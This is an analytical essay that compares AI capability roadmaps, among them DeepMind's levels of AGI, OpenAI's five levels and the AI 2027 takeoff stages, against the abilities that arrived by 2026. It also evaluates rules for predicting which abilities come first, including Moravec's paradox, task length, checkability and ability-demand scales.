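Todd assessed forecasts of the pace of AI progress, not the order of milestones, but the errors varied greatly in size. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

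## Ladders towards general AI drawn up since 2023

More recent ladders describe the whole route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whereas the surveys asked researchers about separate tasks. AGI roughly means an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Google DeepMind's ladder rates how good a system is and how much it does without people. OpenAI's ladder lists types of AI, from chatbots to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. AI 2027, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and then surpassing people at everything.

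### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed one scale for performance and another for autonomy. The performance scale compares a system with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system's written English would be compared only with that of fluent writers. It applies both to narrow systems, which do one or a few tasks, and to general systems, which do a wide range of mental tasks and can learn new ones.

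| Performance level | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least as good as the top 10% | Grammarly | None |
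| 4: Exceptional (at first called Virtuoso) | At least as good as the top 1% | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they thought ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so they called it an "Emerging AGI".

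By definition, two of these levels could arrive together, but a higher one could not arrive before a lower one. Morris and colleagues did not specify the order in which a general system would acquire particular skills, but they warned that it could matter for safety, for instance if a system learned chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics.

Nobody can say for certain whether a "Competent AGI" existed by December 2026, because Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and didn't specify how many tasks a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the percentile levels need further specification and that there is no fixed procedure for revising them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept the two dimensions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, they criticise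 the choice between only "narrow" and "general" and propose five degrees of generality instead.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

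If two equally good professionals did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. A score of 41.3% is therefore not far below the level of a typical professional, though the model may do some kinds of project very well and others hardly at all. On this evidence, the best public model was nearly "Competent" at freelance work.

The autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide the work.

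| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Reading a sign with a translation app |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI are equal partners | Training against a chess program |
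| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance science, as in protein folding |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself (not yet possible in 2023) |

Morris and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a choice. Better systems make higher levels possible, but people may still prefer a lower one. The levels still imply an order, because Morris and colleagues expected level 4 to become practical with an "Expert AGI" and level 5 only with an "Exceptional AGI" or a superintelligence. AI would therefore lead scientific work before it could act as a fully autonomous agent.

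### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a list of five levels that put agents before scientific discovery, and Bloomberg published the details. The table combines the short definitions in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) with the fuller ones that the news site PYMNTS took from Bloomberg's report.

| Level | Short definition | Fuller definition | First clear example |
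|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Can converse with people | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (short definition only) |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations | New mathematics, 2026 |
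| 5: Organisations | AI that can do the work of an organisation | The same | None |

OpenAI said publicly that the levels were meant to "categorize and track AI progress", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). That describes a classification, but OpenAI also told employees that it was at level 1 and approaching level 2, which implies that it expected to reach the levels in order.

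Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on OpenAI's five-level scale. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and none of the levels matches this definition. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Misnaming and Other Issues*, argues that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI reportedly called the five levels a scale of "human-level" AI.

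By the short definitions, the first four levels arrived in the order OpenAI listed them, which gives a τ of 1. A random ordering of five items has a 1 in 120 chance of matching that well. But OpenAI already had chatbots when it wrote the list and thought reasoners were close, and an AI that can run an organisation presumably needs most of the other abilities. The only pair that was hard to order was agents and innovators, and a random guess had a 50% chance of getting it right.

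### Whether innovators overtook agents

Whether agents arrived before AI proved major new theorems depends on how much an agent has to do. If taking a few actions on a website is enough, agents came first, in 2025. If an agent has to work for several days without help, as in the fuller definition, it's doubtful that agents had arrived even by late 2026.

By OpenAI's own data, its agents were still far from this standard. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In November the best model still failed to match the professional on 58.7% of the freelance projects, while AI was already producing new mathematics.

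OpenAI's definition of an innovator, "AI that can aid in invention", is just as loose. AlphaFold fits it well and was helping biologists in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The definition doesn't exclude narrow systems, though OpenAI may have had only general ones in mind.

| What counts | Order of arrival | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions, general systems only | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (organisations open) | 1 |
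| The same, but agents must work reliably for several days | Chatbots, reasoners, innovators (agents and organisations open) | 0.78 |
| Short definitions, with narrow systems included | Innovators, chatbots, reasoners, agents (organisations open) | 0.4 |

Progress on agents and on research mathematics is better described as overlapping than as one overtaking the other. AI could do research mathematics after agents could place an online order but before they could reliably complete most freelance jobs. Research mathematics and freelance work also make different demands, because a mathematician can state a problem in full and a computer can often check the proof, whereas a freelancer has to work out what the client wants from an incomplete brief.

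Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's ladders can both be right despite their opposite orders, because they define an agent differently. Morris and colleagues' level 5 agent needs no continuous supervision, behaves as people intend and consults them when necessary, while OpenAI's short definition requires none of this. No agent that met the level 5 description had arrived by December 2026, though AI was already leading some scientific work.

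### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 has much more precise stages. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four and estimates how much each would speed up improvements in AI software.

| Stage | Definition | Date in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. With 5% of its computing budget, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. | March 2027 | 5 times |
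| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of the median one | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

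A superhuman coder would speed up coding perhaps a hundredfold but AI progress only fivefold, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI help would need about 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, 19 more to reach the superintelligent researcher and 95 more to reach superintelligence. They expected the whole sequence to take only about a year, because each stage would help to build the next. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

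The definitions fix the order of the stages, so the forecast can be wrong only about the length of the gaps between them. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a superhuman coder can't arrive after a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. They gave a 15% chance that both would arrive at the same time, citing Moravec's paradox and people's "general inability to guess which skills will turn out to be harder than others".

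In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the same method for the steps leading to the coder. The AI first handles month-long projects in small codebases, then large codebases, then vague instructions without tests, then several linked projects, then the specialised work of an AI company. After that it has to become 30 times faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the AI has to reach them in order.

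The abilities themselves needn't arrive in this order. Speed and cost come near the end of Lifland and Jurkovic's list, but they estimated that in early 2025 AI was already about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks and, on average, five to ten times cheaper. A ladder built this way can get a perfect score even if its authors didn't know which abilities were harder.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, also made a testable prediction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would scare people before AI bioterrorism did. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised their official ratings of their models' biological abilities, but it was still unclear how well AI could hack unaided. In August 2026 OpenAI placed extra restrictions on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking ability. The companies' formal warnings about biology came first,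 but break-ins by AI agents have probably caused more public alarm.

### The authors' grades for AI 2027

None of the four stages had arrived by December 2026, and the scenario didn't expect any of them before March 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment of the scenario's earlier predictions, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It also found that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

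The scenario predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. They considered the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but called the mid-2026 section more of a miss, mainly because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

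Part of the improvement may come from the grading method, because the August update left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The February grades also depended on judgement. For example, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on a graph they had published that contained an error.

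The first milestone has also changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", which is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

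### How much AI research AI was doing

AI 2027 predicts that coding will be automated before the rest of AI research, and the companies' 2026 figures are mostly consistent with that order. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

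The gap between coding and research judgement may be closing. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The August update to AI 2027 mentions preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research judgement, though only on tasks with checkable answers. If these results hold up, a superhuman researcher might arrive soon after a superhuman coder, or at the same time.

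Measuring how much all this speeds up progress is harder. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR then studied the company from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR found that AI was mainly helping researchers and couldn't yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

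AI 2027 predicted a 1.9-fold speed-up by the end of 2026. METR's result, which uses a different baseline, is similar and far below the fivefold speed-up that should come with a superhuman coder.

Researchers disagree about how individual productivity translates into overall progress. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research doubts this and guesses, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. If Redwood is right and the employees' answers were accurate, progress should already have been close to doubling in April. How quickly the later stages of AI 2027 would follow one another depends on the same relationship.

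### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

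By mid-August the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The agents often needed help, but so do human interns. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition, which includes no required success rate. Other people had expected more. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the promised intern as a system that would run experiments autonomously and make small discoveries.

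### Foresight or self-fulfilment

OpenAI's success with its intern target is weak evidence of foresight, because the company chose and defined the target, paid for the work and judged the result. AI Productivity, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI had also refocused its entire research operation around building an AI researcher.

The same doubt applies to the five levels. A company that believes agents come after reasoners will build reasoners first, and its competitors may copy whatever works. AlphaFold shows how much the choice of project can affect the order. Google DeepMind worked directly on a scientific problem and had a narrow "innovator" before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

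Companies' efforts alone don't explain the order in which abilities arrived. AI mathematicians came before agents that could do paid work, even though the much larger market for agents gave companies more reason to build them. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, but few people used them, and in October the best agent could match professionals on only 2.5% of freelance projects. Planning and funding an ability also doesn't guarantee that it will arrive on time, as DARPA had found with its driverless vehicle.

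The abilities probably arrived in this order partly because some depend on others. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Agents need to plan and correct their mistakes, so they benefit from better reasoning. OpenAI also knew about its own unreleased work on reasoning when it wrote the levels, so it could predict the next step much more easily than the later ones.

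AI 2027 is better evidence of foresight, since its authors had no control over what the companies built. It also explained in advance that coding would be easier to automate than choosing experiments, because there is more data on coding and the results are easier to check. However, the companies had been open about wanting to automate coding, which made the prediction easier.

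## Rules for which abilities come first

The AI 2027 forecasters put coding before research because coding has plentiful data and is easy to check. These two criteria could help rank almost any two abilities. A general rule that worked would be useful because the surveyed experts ranked milestones only slightly better than chance. Researchers have proposed rules based on evolution, how long a task takes, how easily a computer can check the answer, and the mental abilities a task requires.

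### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was hard or impossible for them to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Narayanan quotes the passage in his essay for AI as Normal Technology.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He wrote that the large sensory and motor areas of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning isn't especially difficult in itself, and that people find it harder than walking because evolution has had much less time to make them good at it.

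The rule was most clearly right about mathematics coming before housework. AI proved a theorem worthy of a top journal in 2026, when robots probably still couldn't fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. The rule was most clearly wrong about vision. Computers became good at recognising objects around 2012, about a decade before they could write a decent school essay, although sight is hundreds of millions of years older than writing.

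Systematic evidence on Moravec's paradox is scarce. If the paradox held for tasks in general, the questions people find hardest should be the easiest for machines. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found no consistent pattern of this kind, but it used only written questions, so it is weak evidence about Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement.

### Erdil's ranking of jobs

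The forecaster Ege Erdil corrected part of the evolutionary argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, but he estimates that the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. Evolution therefore can only have improved the brain's design and the way it learns, rather than storing a billion years of experience in it directly.

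On this view, people have a large advantage over machines at a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but Erdil argues that an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species does it badly.

Erdil also offers a way to apply the rule without knowing any evolutionary history. Where natural selection has strongly shaped a skill, nearly everyone is good at it, so the gap between average people and the best is small. A large gap among people with the same amount of training therefore suggests that AI will automate the task early. Intuition misleads us about which tasks AI will automate early because we call a task hard when the best people are far better than the rest, as in chess, and easy when almost everyone does it well.

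Erdil's other factor is training data. He expects AI to do well early where it can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. Combining the two, he expected AI to take over these kinds of work relatively early, in whole or in part:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, although good data was scarce
- software engineering, which has plenty of data
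- novels, music and digital art
- the parts of senior management that can be done remotely, mostly by making managers more productive

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer because their work needs dexterity. He thought working in person wouldn't protect a job by itself, and gave teachers and pharmacists as examples.

Mathematics and software have gone as Erdil expected. Software was an easy prediction in December 2024, when AI was already writing code, but research mathematics was a bolder one. He didn't rank the four kinds of early work against one another, so his list only divides work into an early group and a later one.

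Driving depends heavily on perception, so his rule would put it in the late group, but Waymo had been carrying the public in driverless cars for four years when he wrote. He put senior management in the early group, but AI has yet to take over much of it.

### Narayanan's case against the paradox

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. His main objection is the biased choice of tasks described earlier, which means nobody has tested the paradox on a representative set.

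In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, difficulty for people has no relation to difficulty for machines. If we remove the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, as researchers tend to do, every remaining task fits the paradox and the correlation goes from 0 to −1.

Nobody knows in advance which tasks are hopeless, which weakens the possible defense that forecasters don't care about trivial or hopeless tasks either. Proving theorems and predicting stock prices are both hard for people, for example, and a forecaster can't use the paradox to tell which of them machines will master. Narayanan's objection is therefore strong against using the paradox to rank hard intellectual tasks, but weaker against the narrower claim that robots will be slow to acquire physical skills.

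Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Narayanan points out that such programs work only in narrow settings with complete rules, like chess. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list among the things that are hard for machines. He suspects abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn in isolation.

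Vision is Narayanan's best historical example. Researchers once cited it as proof of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book, but according to Narayanan, researchers weren't yet using graphics chips to run them. He warns that robotics could improve just as suddenly, so the paradox is not a good reason to assume that manual jobs are safe.

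Narayanan's own forecast has done less well. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Within the year, AI was proving major theorems and OpenAI had released hundreds of papers with AI-created solutions. He had also written that if the paradox were true, scientific research would be automated before folding clothes, and something close to that has happened in mathematics.

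He can fairly reply that mathematics is the part of science with the clearest rules. He had suggested that AI's reasoning might be limited by a lack of "verifiers", meaning quick ways to check whether an answer is right. An AI can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which were good, the way it can play millions of chess games and learn which it won. His suggestion about verifiers has held up much better than his broader claim about science.

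Narayanan concludes that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to adapt. That is reasonable advice about jobs but much less reassuring about hacking, where a single attacker can use a new ability straight away.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which American jobs computers could take over. They identified perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence as the three bottlenecks. They expected a first wave of automation to reach transport, logistics, production and much office work, and a second to come only after engineers had overcome the bottlenecks in creativity and social intelligence.

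Manipulating objects has been as hard to automate as Frey and Osborne expected, but creative work has been easier than they expected. AI was writing essays, making pictures and proving new theorems while people still drove nearly all trucks and taxis, so abilities from the second wave arrived before the first wave was complete. In a later reappraisal, Frey and Osborne accepted that generative AI had weakened the creative and social bottlenecks, but argued that dealing with people face to face remained much harder to automate.

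In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) traces Frey and Osborne's mistake to their account of how computers work. They thought a programmer had to write rules for every situation, so computers would do best "when a problem can be specified" and success is easy to measure. Modern AI learns from examples instead, and often nobody knows what rules it is using.

Erdil thinks that forecasters keep making this kind of error because they assume the next tasks AI learns will resemble the ones it can already do. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil would extrapolate trends only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For the rest, he would estimate their difficulty from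 the brain's computing power, the available data and the cost of feedback.

Half of Frey and Osborne's rule still holds. Tasks are easier to automate when success can be measured, but the reason now is that measurement lets a machine learn by trial and error.

### The length of the task

METR's time horizons suggest another rule, that AI will master tasks in order of how long they take a skilled person. This is probably because longer tasks have more steps at which to fail. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it halves its error rate, it has the same chance of completing 138.

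Task length predicts difficulty on METR's own software and research tasks. METR's fitted curves imply that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An AI that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

The history of language models fits this rule well. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds at most. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. In mid-January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered this much too conservative. She correctly predicted that horizons would lengthen but underestimated the pace, as we would expect if the rule predicts order better than dates.

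The exact horizons are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different ways of handling the human task times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 if those times were systematically wrong.

Length also predicts very little about the order in which AI became able to do short tasks. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose by almost the same amount each time length doubled. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

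Other measures of task size predict success even less well. METR found that the price of a freelance programming job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. The length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it, probably because answering a question about a long film doesn't take many more steps than answering one about a short clip.

The rule fails most clearly between domains. METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about 2 minutes. In METR's earlier comparison, AI was far behind at using a computer by looking at the screen. In one test of this skill, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can make an AI fail even a ten-second task.

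That comparison is from 2025, and computer use has improved since. OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra as the world's best model for computer use, but it could still be worse at that than at software.

### Answers that a computer can check

Companies now train models partly by reinforcement learning. A model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful methods more likely. This is quick when a computer can run code or check a proof, but slow or unreliable when people have to judge the result or when nobody will know for years whether a decision was right.

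This rule explains why coding and mathematics have improved so quickly, and why AI writes most of Anthropic's code but leads a much smaller share of its research.

METR tested the contrast more directly in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that needed judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

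These results are the best evidence for the rule, but they may exaggerate it. Researchers can easily measure progress on tasks that a computer can score, so they will notice it there first. METR adds that any automatically scored task can also serve as training material, which makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate AI's usefulness in practice. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a computer scored it.

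How easily results can be checked has also failed to predict which abilities come first. Every game of Angry Birds produces a score, but by early 2023 AI had not beaten the best players. By then it could already write a school history essay, although no automatic test of an essay's quality exists. It learned to write mainly from a huge amount of human text.

A better version of the rule would be that an ability comes early if there are plenty of examples to copy or if a machine can practise it many times and have its attempts scored reliably. Writing code meets both conditions, while essay writing meets the first and chess the second. Housework has met neither, because few people record their hand movements and the damage a robot causes limits how much it can practise.

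Explanations based on data and on evolution often predict the same order, as they do for mathematics and housework, so we need cases where they disagree to tell them apart. Object recognition and driving both rely on ancient perceptual abilities, but the web is full of photographs and cameras can record driving cheaply. Both arrived earlier than the evolutionary rule would suggest. Running a large company is a new skill in evolutionary terms, but good data on it is scarce, and AI can't yet do it. The data explanation fits all three cases better. Three cases chosen with hindsight can't settle the matter, but they suggest that Moravec's paradox holds mostly because people rarely write down what they do without thinking.

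### Measuring what a task demands

All these rules describe a task by one or two features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) uses 18 scales instead. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing what one doesn't know, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person.

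Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. The moved-toy puzzle, which Brooks would give an eight-year-old, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand at least as much of that ability as of any other. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

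To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer each question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. This measure resembles the share of correctly ordered pairs on a roadmap.

| Information used for the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
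|---|---|---|---|
| All the demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only length, unusualness and how hard the answer is to guess | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The figures for the simpler methods come from the supplement to Zhou and colleagues' Nature paper. For the overall rating, they asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. This is the closest they came to testing intuition, although the ratings came from a model rather than a person. The detailed ratings did clearly better than the overall rating on familiar tasks but only slightly better on new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three tests to real forecasting.

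Microsoft was one of the institutions behind the work, and its summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on this measure, which isn't the percentage of correct predictions. The score was also for new questions from familiar tasks, and it fell to 0.85 for new tasks.

The scales are also useful for defining milestones. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests require different levels of reasoning. The question of whether reasoning is easy for machines, as Moravec thought, is therefore too vague. A roadmap would have to specify the level of reasoning and the other abilities the test requires.

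Some researchers have tried to identify the basic abilities of language models statistically. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, notes that different studies found one, two or three such abilities, depending on the models and tests. Its own scales stay the same when new models appear, which matters for comparing abilities over many years.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to tie the levels to human performance. If a share p of all people could answer a question, its level is −log p in a chosen base. In base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. They find that AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in its other abilities. They also argue that people and AI tend to fail on the same questions once difficulty is measured well, contrary to a literal reading of Moravec's paradox.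 But they had to estimate the world population's success rates by asking a language model to extrapolate, mainly from school and reasoning tests, so the levels are rough.

### From demands to an order of arrival

Zhou and colleagues predicted whether existing models would succeed, not which abilities would come next. Predicting the order in which abilities arrive would also require estimating how quickly each one is improving.

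Suppose models are at level 3 in reasoning and gain one level a year, and are at level 4 in knowledge and gain a quarter of a level a year. They could do a task that needs level 5 reasoning and level 3 knowledge after two years, but one that needs level 3 reasoning and level 5 knowledge only after four. A single difficulty rating that added the two demands together would be the same for both tasks.

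A forecaster who has measured a task's demands still has to guess which training methods will work, because the rates depend on what companies do. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improved logic and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other people. A forecaster in 2023 who assumed that companies would keep building larger models would have expected knowledge to pull ahead and been surprised by the gains in reasoning.

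We can try the simpler rules on the six milestones from the 2016 survey. In the table, we again assume that the Angry Birds and laundry milestones have not yet been met. The task lengths are rough guesses, from under a minute for folding a shirt to months for proving a theorem.

| Rule | Order | Pairs right | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 experts' forecast | Angry Birds, laundry, essay, Python, Putnam, theorems | 5 of 14 | −0.29 |
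| Shortest first | Laundry, Angry Birds, Python, essay, Putnam, theorems | 6 of 14 | −0.14 |
| The experts' order reversed | Theorems, Putnam, Python, essay, laundry, Angry Birds | 9 of 14 | 0.29 |
| Written tasks first, and shortest first within each group | Python, essay, Putnam, theorems, laundry, Angry Birds | 14 of 14 | 1 |

The experts had roughly ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people, so reversing their order comes close to applying Moravec's paradox literally. The reversed order is more accurate than theirs, but it puts theorems before simple code. Ranking by task length gets all six pairs of written tasks right, but every comparison with a game or a chore wrong.

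Checkability predicts the order little better than chance here. If we count code, mathematics and Angry Birds as checkable, it predicts four pairs correctly and three incorrectly, and doesn't rank the rest. The supply of written examples correctly predicts all eight comparisons between the written tasks and the other two, but doesn't rank the written tasks among themselves. Combining the supply of examples with task length gives the perfect score in the last row.

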